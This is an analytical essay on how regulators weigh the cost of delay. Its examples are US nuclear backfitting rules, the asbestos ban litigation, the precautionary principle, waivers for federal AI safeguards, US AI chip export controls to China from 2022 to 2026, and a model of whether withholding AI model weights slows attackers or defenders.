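The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses the country's reactors and can later order changes to them, called backfits. Under the rule *Backfitting* in the eCFR, the government's online code of regulations, the NRC may order most backfits only if they would substantially increase safety or security and the increase justifies the cost. The costs listed in the rule include "the cost of facility downtime or the cost of construction delay". This is a net-benefit test, and the burden of meeting it falls on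 the regulator.

The cost of downtime can decide whether a safety improvement passes the test. Suppose a new safety valve would halve a reactor's chance of a severe accident, from one in 20,000 a year to one in 40,000, and that such an accident would cost $50 billion. The valve would prevent an expected loss of $1.25 million a year, or $37.5 million over 30 years, so at a cost of $20 million it passes. But if installing it shuts the plant for an extra 20 days, at $1 million a day in lost electricity sales, the cost rises to $40 million and the valve fails. The NRC could avoid that extra cost by letting the owner wait until the next refuelling, when the reactor is off anyway, and the rule requires it to consider scheduling.

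The test refers to the costs "for that facility", which seems to mean the owner's losses. These can differ from the public's losses, as they did with Genentech's sales in 1987. If a gas plant can replace the missing electricity at slightly higher cost, customers lose only the difference, though the extra pollution may also do harm.

When the NRC finds that a change is necessary for "adequate protection" of the public, it must order the change whatever the cost, though it may choose the cheaper of two adequate methods. According to the NRC's backfitting guidelines, a court of appeals struck down the 1985 version of the rule in 1987 because it was ambiguous about whether costs could influence what counted as adequate. The agency issued a clearer version the following year.

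Whether a proposal must pass the cost test therefore depends on whether the NRC considers it necessary for adequate protection, which has no numerical definition. After the Fukushima disaster of 2011, the NRC ordered American plants to keep portable pumps and generators for long power failures. It classed this equipment as necessary for adequate protection, so the order didn't have to pass the cost test. Its staff later proposed requiring filters at certain older reactors to trap radioactive particles when operators vented steam in an accident, and this proposal did have to pass the test. The staff's calculations did not show that the benefits exceeded the costs, so they relied partly on benefits they could not quantify. The commissioners declined to order the filters in 2013.

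The backfit rule lets the owner of a licensed plant demand that the NRC justify a new requirement, whereas a company that wants to build a plant has to show that its design is safe enough. A month of delay may cost the public the same in both cases, but the NRC has to count that cost only when the plant is already licensed.

### Benefits as part of the NRC's mission

Congress addressed this gap in the ADVANCE Act, which became law in July 2024 as part of Public Law 118-67. The act gave the NRC a year to rewrite its mission statement to include a commitment to efficient licensing that does not "unnecessarily limit" the use of nuclear energy or its benefits to society. This requirement is weaker than the backfit rule because it applies to the wording of a mission statement, does not require an estimate, and does not define which limits are unnecessary.

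President Trump went further in an order published in the Federal Register as *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025). He accused the NRC of guarding against the most remote risks while neglecting the "severe domestic and geopolitical costs of such risk aversion". He also pointed out that other energy sources carry risks, including pollution that can damage health. This is a sound argument for counting the cost of delay, because people who don't get nuclear power will use those other sources.

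The order says the NRC "shall consider" the benefits of nuclear power to economic and national security when it issues licences, in addition to safety, health and the environment. It does not tell the agency how to weigh these against each other or require it to publish an estimate for each reactor. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Directs Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025) describes the aim as balancing safety concerns with the benefits of nuclear energy.

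An order cannot override the Atomic Energy Act, which forbids the NRC to license a reactor that would endanger public health and safety. A reactor's benefits therefore cannot make up for a missing safety finding. But they can influence how much evidence the NRC asks for, how pessimistic its assumptions are and how many precautions it demands beyond adequate protection. Outsiders would struggle to tell whether the agency had weighed the benefits too heavily or not at all, and the order gives nobody a right to sue over how it weighed them.

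The order's deadlines are much easier to enforce. The NRC must decide on a new reactor within 18 months and on the continued operation of an old one within a year, and these deadlines are paused only if the applicant is at fault. The order also limits the hourly fees that the agency can collect, so a slow review would cost the NRC money.

### What the NRC had changed by late 2026

Trump's executive order gave the NRC 18 months, until 23 November 2026, to finish rewriting its regulations. In March, NRC officials said they were on target, according to Nuclear News' *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline* (2026). By September, the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) showed 15 of the final rules expected in 2027, including the main ones on reactor licensing and radiation. On that schedule, the rewrite will take longer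 than the order allows the NRC for licensing a reactor.

The rules the NRC did finish mostly save time without requiring anyone to weigh costs and benefits. In October it adopted a rule that lets companies reuse the evidence from the energy or war department's review of a design that department has already authorised. This was the first major change to reactor regulations completed under the order (gHale, *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd*, 2026). In November the agency announced that its independent committee of safety experts would concentrate on significant issues, including "truly novel or noteworthy" technologies (Newsroom America, *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing*, 2026). Newsroom America also reported that another new rule is meant to settle most contested licensing hearings in about a year and the simplest in six months.

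Reusing good test data is as easy to defend as the FDA's cuts in paperwork. Narrowing the committee's work is riskier. The committee will save time on routine designs, but someone has to decide in advance which designs are routine, and an outside reviewer is most useful when the agency gets that wrong.

The largest proposal is the NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, issued in July 2026. The agency says that it considered the benefits of nuclear power in drafting the proposal, as the order requires. It estimates that the changes would save the NRC and the industry $1.86 billion, mostly in compliance costs, or $1.26 billion with future savings discounted at 3% a year and $802 million at 7%. The proposal's summary of costs and benefits includes no value for getting electricity sooner or for any change in accident risk, the two quantities that matter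 most to a decision about delay.

One provision does call for a direct comparison. The NRC has long preferred sites with few people nearby, but it would now allow a reactor in a more densely populated area if an assessment of the risks and benefits to society justified it. The assessment could include the deaths from air pollution that a reactor near a city would prevent by replacing a coal plant. It is still unclear how strict the test will be, because the NRC has not yet written the guidance.

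Trump had also asked for "stringent thresholds" before the NRC could demand design changes during construction. Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* reports that the agency's main response is to stop ordering changes to certified designs just to make reactors more alike. This seems a modest concession, since the NRC could still order changes for safety reasons. Companies could also make more of their own changes without approval, which may save more time. The NRC cites the Vogtle plant in Georgia, where some changes that needed its approval may not have mattered for safety.

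A separate NRC proposal would replace a balancing duty with numerical limits and thresholds. American operators must currently keep radiation doses "as low as is reasonably achievable" (ALARA), which means reducing them below the legal limits as far as is practical given the cost. ALARA rests on a model in which even a tiny dose carries some risk. Trump's order calls that model unscientific, although a 2006 review by the US National Academies found the evidence consistent with it. NRC officials told reporters that ALARA had led to excessive conservatism and subjective expectations at very low doses, according to Power Magazine.

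Fixed thresholds would be more predictable and would end arguments over trivial doses. But if workers' exposure was already below the threshold, an operator would presumably not have to install a cheap shield that would halve it. ALARA was meant to require such improvements. Its critics are right that an open-ended duty to improve can become expensive, but the NRC could have addressed this by setting a dollar value for a given reduction in dose and telling operators to stop once a further reduction would cost more than it was worth.

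In September the Senate Appropriations Committee published a letter asking the NRC to justify each of its changes and to account for the staff time and money spent on 27 rulemakings. The committee supports efficient regulation but questions whether the agency has examined the changes' combined effect on safety. The concern is reasonable because changes that each look harmless could together remove several safeguards against the same accident.

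### The asbestos ban in court

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 let the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) restrict a chemical that posed an "unreasonable risk". To decide whether a risk was unreasonable, the EPA had to weigh it against the chemical's benefits and the economic effects of restricting it. The agency also had to choose the "least burdensome" restriction that gave adequate protection, and to support its decision with substantial evidence, a stricter standard than courts apply to most regulations.

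The EPA spent ten years preparing a ban on asbestos, a mineral fibre that causes lung cancer and other fatal diseases. The 1989 rule would have ended almost all uses in three stages. The agency estimated that it would save 202 lives, or 148 if it discounted lives saved in the future, at a cost of $450 million to $800 million. The cost per life saved was about $2 million to $5 million, which was not high by the standards of the time.

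Manufacturers sued, and in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991) the Fifth Circuit, a federal court of appeals, threw out most of the ban. The court first objected to the EPA's procedure. The agency had estimated some exposures by analogy with other products, but told the companies only after the hearings ended, when they could no longer challenge the method.

The judges then considered whether the EPA had chosen the least burdensome restriction. The EPA had compared a ban with no further regulation, and had not properly costed anything in between, such as warning labels or limits on particular uses. The court said the EPA should have started with the mildest option and moved to stricter ones only when that option left too much risk, calculating the costs and benefits at each step. An agency that wanted a total ban therefore had to show why every milder measure would fail.

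The court also found faults in the EPA's calculations. The agency had counted lives saved only until 2000 and treated later ones as an unquantified benefit, even though asbestos diseases take decades to develop. It had also discounted benefits from when people breathed in the fibres rather than when they would fall ill. The judges accepted that unquantified benefits could decide a close case but said they could not produce a "wholesale shift on the balance beam".

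The EPA also had not adequately studied whether cars with asbestos-free brakes would crash more often, even though brakes and similar products accounted for most of the lives the ban would save. Some replacement fibres might themselves cause cancer. The court held that once companies presented credible evidence of such dangers, the agency had to evaluate them.

Last came the price of each life. The court singled out several products for which the EPA's own figures looked poor.

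| Product | Cost of the ban | Lives saved | Cost per life saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asbestos pipe | $128–227 million | 3 | $43–76 million |
| Shingles | $23–34 million | 0.32 | $72–106 million |
| Coatings | $46–181 million | 3.33 | $14–54 million |
| Paper products | $4–5 million | 0.60 | $7–8 million |

The judges remarked that, over the same period, toothpicks would kill about twice as many Americans as the bans on pipe, shingles and coatings would save.

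This last criticism has some merit. Pipe, shingles and coatings made up roughly half of the total cost but less than 5% of the lives saved, which the average across all products hid. The EPA could have dropped them and kept nearly all of the benefit for about half the cost. But the court sent back the bans on all the products still in commerce, including those with a much better ratio of lives saved to cost, and left in force only the bans on new uses and on products that companies had already stopped making.

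The requirement to estimate the costs of every milder option was probably the most damaging part of the ruling. Each option needs its own estimates of exposure, compliance and substitutes for dozens of products, and a company can challenge any of those estimates. The EPA did not complete another restriction on an existing chemical under that section of the law until 2019, three years after Congress rewrote it. A lack of money and political will also contributed to the long gap, but the EPA had a strong reason not to try again after a decade of work had ended in defeat.

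### Cost after the 2016 amendment

In 2016 Congress amended the Toxic Substances Control Act so that the EPA first decides whether a chemical poses an unreasonable risk "without consideration of costs or other nonrisk factors". If it does, the agency must restrict the chemical until the unreasonable risk is gone. Congress also removed the requirement that the restrictions be the "least burdensome" ones.

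If regulators may not consider the benefits that come with a risk, they can hardly call it unreasonable in the ordinary sense. In practice, the EPA compares the risk with benchmarks, such as a one-in-10,000 lifetime chance of cancer for workers. The law has thus moved from a net-benefit test towards a threshold of acceptable risk, like the one in British nuclear regulation.

The agency does consider costs when it chooses how to remove the risk. It must publish a statement on the chemical's benefits, the rule's economic consequences and the cost-effectiveness of at least one main alternative, and take these into account as far as practicable. It can also grant a temporary exemption for a critical use that has no feasible safer substitute, or if the restriction would seriously disrupt the economy, national security or vital infrastructure. A company can use these provisions to argue for more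 time or a different method, but it can't defeat a restriction simply by showing that the costs exceed the benefits.

The amendment also changed the default for new chemicals. Under the 1976 law, a company could generally start production if the EPA had not acted within 90 days of receiving notice, or within 180 if the agency extended the review. Now the EPA has to reach a decision on the risk before production can start.

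In March 2024 the EPA used its new powers to ban chrysotile, the only type of asbestos that American companies still imported. Cost influenced the timetable. The EPA gave chlorine manufacturers that relied on asbestos filters at least five years to convert their plants, partly because water utilities need chlorine to make drinking water safe. A sudden ban might have harmed more people than it protected. Industry groups challenged the rule in the Fifth Circuit, the same court that had rejected the earlier ban. In June 2025 the EPA told the court that it would reconsider the rule, but dropped that plan in July.

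### Duties that cover many regulators

Most major US regulations must also satisfy Executive Order 12866, which President Clinton signed in 1993. An agency must assess costs and benefits and, where the law allows, adopt a rule only after a "reasoned determination that the benefits of the intended regulation justify its costs". For the largest rules, it must prepare a detailed regulatory impact analysis. The word "justify" lets agencies count benefits that can't be measured in money. Companies can't sue under the order, so enforcement depends on a White House office that reviews drafts and can send them back. Trump extended this review to independent agencies in 2025, and the NRC's October 2026 rule on previously authorised reactor designs includes a section on it.

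The order also applies to repeals, so an agency that abolishes a safety rule should count the lost protection as a cost, just as an agency that creates one should count the lost benefits of the product. But Executive Order 14192, which Trump signed in January 2025, requires agencies to identify ten existing rules for repeal for each new one and limits the total cost of new regulation. That limit doesn't account for benefits, so a rule that cost $50 million and prevented $500 million of harm would use up as much of an agency's allowance as a rule that cost the same and prevented nothing.

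Circular A-4, a document from the White House budget office, contains the instructions for these calculations. Trump's January 2025 order revoked the 2023 version, which discounted future costs and benefits at 2% a year, and restored the 2003 version, which uses both 3% and 7%. The choice of rate makes a considerable difference to precautions that cost money now and prevent harm later. The benefits of the $20 million safety valve are worth $28 million today at 2%, $24.5 million at 3%, and $15.5 million at 7%. At 7%, the valve would therefore fail the cost-benefit test even if the plant never had to shut down for it.

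The 2003 circular suggests that an agency might postpone a rule when further research could resolve a large uncertainty, but that it should weigh the value of waiting against the costs of delay. Delaying a rule usually means delaying protection for people. A duty to analyse every cost of caution can itself prolong that delay, as the ten years of work on asbestos showed.

European advocates of the precautionary principle have mostly worried about delays in taking preventive measures. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) describes the principle as holding that governments should not postpone such measures for lack of scientific certainty if the delay may have irreversible consequences. The paper argues that the principle obliges states under international law to regulate AI because of the possible risk of human extinction. On its own, this version of the principle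 gives a regulator little help when the preventive measure would also cause irreversible losses, for example by holding up a medicine.

The European Commission addressed that problem in its February 2000 guidelines, the *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle*. Under these guidelines, a government that invokes the principle should examine the benefits and costs of both action and inaction, including an economic analysis where appropriate and feasible. It should also keep measures proportionate and review them as the science develops. The Commission added that the comparison should cover more than money, and that protecting health takes precedence over economic considerations. The guidelines are therefore much weaker than a net-benefit test.

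They also leave the burden of proof flexible. European law already requires companies to show that products such as medicines and pesticides are safe before selling them. For other products, the Commission said governments could shift the burden to the producer case by case but should not do so as a general rule. A regulator following this advice would have to consider what people would lose without the product, but could refuse it without proving that the danger outweighed the loss.

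Britain's growth duty is about as weak as such a duty can be. Under the Deregulation Act 2015, many regulators must "have regard to the desirability of promoting economic growth" and, in particular, consider whether their actions are necessary and proportionate. The duty took effect in 2017, and in 2024 the government extended it to the regulators of energy, water and communications. Official guidance says the duty does not override their other duties, such as protecting the public. A regulator that seriously considers growth and then refuses a product on safety grounds has complied.

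Economic growth is also an imperfect measure of the cost of delay. A treatment that relieves pain in retired people may do little for national output, while a popular gambling app might increase it. A regulator that took the duty literally could prioritize the app over the treatment. A law meant to prevent the loss of benefits should refer to the benefits to users.

### Waivers for the US government's own AI

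In April 2025 the White House budget office issued memorandum M-25-21 on how federal agencies should use AI. It sets minimum safeguards for "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such a system before using it, assess its likely effects, monitor it, train its operators and give people a way to appeal. The memorandum does not regulate when companies may release a model to the public.

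An agency's chief AI officer, in coordination with other relevant officials, can waive any of these safeguards for a particular system. The decision must be in writing and rest on a risk assessment of that system in its context. The officer may grant a waiver if the safeguard would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or if it would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations".

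The ground based on risk amounts to a net-benefit test that counts only effects on safety and rights. Suppose a veterans' hospital wants to use an AI system that detects blood poisoning, and the required tests would take four months. If the system would save 20 patients in that time and its undiscovered faults would kill two, waiting for the tests would increase the risk to patients. But the officer would need evidence for both numbers, and the tests are the most obvious source of evidence about the faults. A small trial in which doctors checked every alert might provide that evidence sooner, and the memorandum allows limited pilot projects.

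The ground based on agency operations is looser. It allows for the cost of delay, but its wording doesn't require that cost to exceed the risk of going without the safeguard. An officer could find that testing would seriously hold up the processing of disability claims and waive the tests, even if the risk assessment showed that the untested system would wrongly reject thousands of people. A careful officer would presumably refuse, but it would be safer to require a finding that the delay would do more harm than skipping the tests.

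It also matters who decides. The NRC does not own the reactors whose backfits it assesses, whereas a chief AI officer works for the agency that wants to use the system and is also responsible for promoting AI there. People whose claims the system rejects have no part in the decision to waive a safeguard. The main checks are that the officer must track waivers, report them to the budget office and publish a summary with the reasons. Those summaries would be more useful if they also had to state how long the safeguard would have taken and how many people the delay would have affected.

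## Export control and the argument that others will supply it anyway

Export controls are meant to cause delay, whereas most safety rules cause it as a side effect of checking a product. A government stops its companies from selling a technology abroad so that a rival country gets it later, in smaller amounts or not at all. In the formula for the cost of delay, m is the months of delay and s is the share of the benefit that nothing makes up for. A drug regulator hopes both will be small, while an official who controls exports wants both to be large for a rival's army.

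American companies lose sales under these controls, which leaves them less money for research. Foreign customers who can't rely on American suppliers may adopt another country's technology, which would reduce American influence over how they use it. The rival also has a stronger reason to build a substitute. Civilians in the rival country lose too, for example if a hospital can't get chips for medical research, but American law does not require officials to count that loss.

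Lost revenue is a better measure of the cost of export controls than it was of the cost of delaying Genentech's heart drug, at least for an analyst who counts only gains and losses to Americans. If Nvidia loses $1 billion of profit on chips it would have sold to China, no American buyer keeps that money instead. But Nvidia loses the profit only if it can't sell the same chips to someone else.

### The tests in the 2018 act

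The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 governs "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers most of the controls. The act's statement of policy, printed in the U.S. Code's *War and National Defense* (2018), allows controls only after "full consideration of the impact on the economy" and only as far as national security or foreign policy requires. The table lists the act's main tests.

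| Subject | What officials must do | Do they need a figure? |
|---|---|---|
| US economy | Consider the impact fully before using controls | No |
| US technological leadership | Evaluate the effect continually and apply the findings | No |
| Emerging technology | Take three factors into account | No |
| Foreign substitutes | Set up a process to judge their quality and quantity | Not explicitly |
| Defence industrial base | Refuse exports that would do it significant harm | No |
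| Speed of licensing | Try to decide within about 30 days | Only to report processing times |

The U.S. Code's *Requirements to identify and control the export of emerging and foundational technologies* requires officials who identify such a technology to consider how far foreign countries have developed it, how controls might affect its development in the United States, and how well controls would limit its spread. The answers would supply much of what a cost-benefit analysis needs, but officials only have to consider them. They could conclude that a control would seriously hurt American laboratories and barely slow foreign ones, and still impose it. The process must include a public comment period, so companies can submit their own estimates.

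The secretary of state must also propose that other countries control the same technology through the international groups that coordinate export lists. If a group has not agreed after three years, the responsible American agency may decide whether national security justifies keeping the control without the other countries, and the control stays in force if the agency does nothing.

The test for harm to the defence industrial base applies only to harm from exporting. The licensing provisions that follow *Administration of export controls* in the U.S. Code require officials to refuse an export if it would significantly reduce the supply of American-made goods the government is likely to buy, the production of goods developed with federal money, or the employment of workers with skills the government needs. An export of specialised tools that let a foreign factory replace an American one might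 fail this test. Refusing an export could also harm the industrial base by depriving an American manufacturer of its largest customer, but the test does not cover that harm.

The act's provision on foreign substitutes requires the Commerce Department to have a process for assessing whether a foreign item of comparable quality is available in large enough quantities to make an American control ineffective. The process must include a way to address such cases. Applying this test properly requires some estimate of foreign output, though the act does not set a number.

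The 30-day goal for licences is a "sense of Congress", an opinion that does not bind the department. An executive order from 1995 requires officials to decide an application within 90 days or refer it to the president. If another department does not respond within 30 days, it is treated as having no objection. This speeds up the review, but the exporter still cannot ship the product until a licence is granted.

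The older Export Administration Act, as reproduced by Justia, required the president's annual report to estimate the economic impact on American industries whenever the United States imposed stricter controls than its partners. The U.S. Code's *Annual report to Congress* now requires a review of how controls affect the country's scientific and technological leadership, which officials can write without dollar figures.

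Companies also have little chance of enforcing these tests in court. The 2018 act exempts export controls from the ordinary procedures for judicial review, so a chip maker can't have a rule struck down for weak cost estimates, as asbestos manufacturers did in 1991. Some of this exemption is justified, because a public trial could reveal intelligence about a rival country's weapons. But it means that officials must largely hold themselves to their duty to consider economic harm.

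### Chip controls from 2022 to 2026

On 7 October 2022 the US Bureau of Industry and Security restricted exports to China of advanced chips and the equipment for making them. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, began selling Chinese customers slower versions that fell just below the limits. A year later the bureau tightened the rules in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), and Nvidia designed another chip, the H20, to meet the new limits.

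The Biden administration's "diffusion rule" of January 2025 extended licensing requirements to most of the world, with exceptions for close allies and for buyers that met security conditions. Companies had until 15 May to comply with most of it, according to *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. Shortly before that date, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. The Commerce Department argued that the rule would have stifled American innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. Both are claims about the harm caution can do, but the announcement did not quantify either.

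The withdrawal left other controls in place. In May 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) told exporters that they still needed licences to supply companies headquartered in China, wherever those companies operated. The law firm Hogan Lovells explains in *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports* that this requirement dated from 2023, before the diffusion rule. Data centres that had received chips without the right licence could keep using them until further notice.

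Policy on sales to China changed several times. Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* recounts that the administration halted sales of the H20 in April 2025 and allowed them again three months later. In January 2026 it made sales of the more powerful H200 possible. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for the H200 and similar or weaker chips going to China.

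Exporters have to meet several conditions to qualify for this review. They must certify that the sale will not delay any order from an American customer or use factory capacity that would otherwise make equally or more advanced chips for Americans. Shipments of a product to China can't exceed half of its shipments to American users. An independent American laboratory has to test the chips, and the Chinese buyer must screen its own customers.

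The January rule therefore counts the cost of delay, but only the delay that exports would cause American buyers. A refusal costs Nvidia little when chips are scarce, because an American customer will buy whatever China doesn't get, but it loses Nvidia a sale when there is a surplus. The rule's conditions block exports in the first case and allow them in the second, without anyone having to estimate the loss.

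The bureau quantified only the paperwork burden. It expected 100 more applications a year, which would take companies 28.3 hours in total. It did not estimate what the sales would be worth to American companies or how much they would speed up Chinese AI. Some of the rule's details are also hard to explain as attempts to slow China down. A Chinese company can get case-by-case review for an H200 in Shanghai, but faces a presumption of denial for the same chip in a data centre it runs abroad.

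From December 2025 to May 2026, the bureau approved the sale of 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, according to AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). If the January conditions applied to all of them, the chipmakers would have to ship at least 1.76 million of the same products to American users before delivering them all. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that the bureau's head, Jeffrey Kessler, pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster.

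Approvals are a poor guide to what China received. The records are marked "Approved, not shipped" (EconoTimes, 2026, *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China*). Kessler told Congress in July that very few H200s had reached mainland China or Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*).

In November 2026 the administration tightened the controls again, this time to stop Chinese companies from renting access to chips they could not buy. Data centres outside China now need a licence for advanced chips if they provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or another country under an American arms embargo. Sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need a licence, though qualifying American companies there are exempt, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues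 Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The commerce secretary had found a "higher-than-normal risk" that chips sold to those five countries would end up elsewhere.

Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reports that the bureau issued the November rule without first asking for comments and gave companies with pending sales 90 days to get licences. A long consultation would have let Chinese companies sign rental contracts before the rule took effect, but without one, nobody outside the government could point out which data centres would lose legitimate customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) gives the rule's purpose as preventing companies from getting round existing restrictions, which amounts to admitting that the earlier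 controls had a large gap.

### What the controls delayed and what they cost

The costs to American companies are easier to measure. After the H20 ban in April 2025, Nvidia reported a $4.5 billion charge, mostly for inventory it could no longer use, and said it had been unable to ship another $2.5 billion worth of H20s that quarter. The inventory loss was largely due to the sudden change in policy. With a year's notice, Nvidia would presumably have made fewer H20s and used the factory capacity for something else.

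*Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling*, a 2024 staff report from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, estimates that export controls on Chinese customers reduced the market value of their American suppliers by about $130 billion. The study covers export controls in general, not just those on AI chips. Market value reflects investors' expectations, which may prove too gloomy, so the figure is better evidence that the costs are substantial than of their exact size.

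At an assumed $25,000 each, the 879,000 H200 and similar chips approved for sale would bring in about $22 billion. Refusing the licences would cost American companies the profit on those sales if the chips had no other buyers, but almost nothing if American data centres bought them all at the same price.

The delay to China is much harder to estimate because nobody can observe what Chinese developers would have done with unlimited chips. One indirect measure is the gap between Chinese and American models. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) cites tests of hacking ability by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. In July 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. In tests from January to September 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

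Chinese developers make most of the leading open-weight models, and they trail American companies by about four to seven months in this field. If they would at best have drawn level without the export controls, the controls account for at most that whole gap. They may account for much less, since American companies were already ahead before 2022. The shrinking gap doesn't prove that the controls failed, because a developer can catch up by training its model on a better model's answers. This technique, called distillation, needs far less computing power than inventing the same abilities.

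The gap between the best models is also a poor measure of how many copies each country can run. A country with fewer chips might build an excellent model and still be unable to run it for all the companies and government offices that want it. This shortage could matter more than a lag of a few months to an army that needs millions of copies working at once, but it matters much less to someone who needs only one copy to design a weapon.

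### Would someone else supply it anyway?

Companies that oppose export controls often argue that a refusal achieves nothing because the buyer will get the technology elsewhere. Some AI companies have put a similar argument into their safety policies. It is a claim about marginal risk, the risk a product adds to what would exist without it, and it needs four premises:

- a substitute exists
- it is as good as the original
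- it arrives as soon
- refusing the sale changes nothing else

If all four are true, refusing the sale prevents no harm. People who make the argument tend to prove that a substitute exists and then assume the rest.

Suppose a rival wants 100,000 chips for two years, which is 2.4 million chip-months of computing. If its supplier refuses, domestic factories can deliver the same number of chips after six months, but each is 60% as powerful. The rival then gets 18 months of computing from the equivalent of 60,000 chips, or 1.08 million chip-months. The refusal therefore deprives it of 1.32 million chip-months, or 55% of what it wanted. If the substitutes were 90% as powerful and arrived after one month, the refusal would deprive it of only 14%.

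China has its own AI chips, so the premise that a substitute exists is true. However, the 2018 act also requires a judgement about quantity, and China can't yet make enough advanced chips to meet its demand. One of the bureau's chip regulations contains a looser version of the argument. If an uncontrolled foreign product "performs the same function" as an American one, officials review the application case by case instead of presuming that they will refuse it. A slow chip could perform the same function as a fast one, and the clause has no requirement about how many the foreign manufacturer can supply. On a generous reading, an exporter would not have to prove the two most important premises, that the foreign chip performs comparably and that enough of them are available.

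Chinese chips seem to be good enough substitutes for many commercial uses, but not for frontier AI. *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026), an article in the state newspaper *Global Times*, quotes Chinese analysts who accept that tighter controls could partly constrain access to advanced computing power. They expect domestic chips to be adequate for affordable AI services, but the newspaper concedes that training the most advanced models is harder. This concession is more credible than its optimism, because a state newspaper has every reason to play down the effect of American controls.

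The same article cites a CNBC report that tighter access to Nvidia chips, together with limits on distillation, could widen the gap between American and Chinese models through 2027. If that is right, Chinese substitutes will not arrive soon enough to make refusal pointless. But such a short-term forecast is weak evidence about the long run, because controls could delay China by a year in 2027 but not at all in 2032 if its factories have caught up.

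Critics and supporters of the controls both have reason to reject the last premise. When Chinese companies can't buy from Nvidia, their orders pay for Chinese factories, and Chinese programmers write software for Chinese chips. In the example, if this extra demand gives the rival the equivalent of 130,000 chips in the following two years instead of 100,000, the rival gains 720,000 chip-months, and the total effect of the refusal shrinks from 1.32 million chip-months to 600,000. If the extra demand added more than 55,000 chips' worth of capacity, the refusal would have helped the rival over the four years as a whole, though it would still have slowed the rival down in the first two.

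The size of this push depends on what China would have done without the controls. The Chinese government wanted a domestic chip industry long before 2022, and after Washington allowed H20 sales to resume in 2025, Beijing discouraged companies from buying the chip. If Beijing would protect Chinese manufacturers from Nvidia anyway, American controls add less to those manufacturers' sales than critics suppose, and lifting the controls would recover less of Nvidia's lost business. The small number of H200 shipments by July 2026 fits this explanation, though companies may also have needed time to meet the export conditions.

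Selling advanced chips to China can slow American developers as well as speed up Chinese ones, because each chip takes up factory capacity that could be used to make one for an American company. The January certificates are meant to rule this out. Refusing to sell also affects third countries. A Malaysian data centre that waits months for a licence might buy Chinese equipment next time, even though nobody in Washington wanted to stop it from buying American equipment.

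The argument is also much weaker for a government than for a single company. Nvidia and AMD can each say that the other would make the sale, and both may be right. But an American rule binds both companies, so neither can replace the other's sales. A government can also remove some foreign substitutes by persuading other countries to impose the same controls, which is a good reason for the act's requirement to seek agreement abroad.

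Even if all four premises hold, the main gain from a sale is the seller's profit, because the buyer could have had an equally good product anyway. An exporter that claims both that its chips are easy for China to replace and that Chinese scientists badly need them is using two different estimates of s.

### Who does withholding a model delay?

A chip sold to one customer is not available to another, but anyone who downloads an AI model's weights can copy them indefinitely. Developers who keep their weights private hope to slow attackers and give defenders, such as software maintainers, time to prepare. Commey models whether withholding weights delays defenders more than attackers. A well-funded spy agency can steal a model or buy access through a middleman, while volunteers who maintain free software mostly can't.

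Commey divides the people affected by a release decision into three groups. Sophisticated attackers look for substitutes if a developer withholds its model. Defenders do too, but have fewer ways to get them. Opportunistic attackers have little skill or money and mostly use whatever is easy to obtain. A developer can offer the model only through its own service, give selected defenders early access before releasing the weights, release the weights at once with safeguards, or release them with hardly any safeguards.

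Each group has a constant chance per unit of time of finding an adequate substitute, at a rate λ, so the average wait is 1/λ years. In Commey's main example λ is 0.95 for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders, which gives average waits of about 1.05 and 1.43 years. The probability that a group still has no substitute after t years is e^(−λt). Releasing the weights therefore raises the capability the group can expect to have at that time by

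q × e^(−λt)

where q is how useful the model is to the group. After one year, 39% of sophisticated attackers and 50% of defenders would still be without a substitute. If the model is equally useful to both, release adds more to the defenders. In general, it adds more to whichever group is slower to find substitutes.

This result supports one part of the argument for open weights, but it does not settle whether to release them. If the model is much more useful for attack than for defence, release can help attackers more than defenders. In one of Commey's examples, attackers find substitutes four times as fast as defenders do, but the model is five times as useful to attackers, so release still helps them slightly more. Opportunistic attackers are a larger problem because their λ is close to zero without release, so release gives them almost the full benefit of the model.

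The model can also be used to test the marginal-risk argument in its most favourable case, where a hostile state already has an equally good model. Withholding then does nothing to the state. Releasing the weights with safeguards is still better only if

Δb + Δh − Δm > ρ × ΔI

Here Δb is the increase in ordinary benefits each year, Δh is the harm that defenders prevent with the model, and Δm is the additional opportunistic misuse. ΔI is a lump sum for harms that persist because nobody can recall the weights, and the discount rate ρ converts it into a yearly amount.

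With the values from Commey's main example, Δb is 0.26, Δm is about 0.21 and ρ × ΔI is about 0.13, in arbitrary units. Without any gain for defenders, release would lose 0.08 units a year, so it is worthwhile if defenders prevent more harm than that. A developer could therefore be right that a hostile state already has the capability and still do harm by publishing, because the state is not the only possible attacker.

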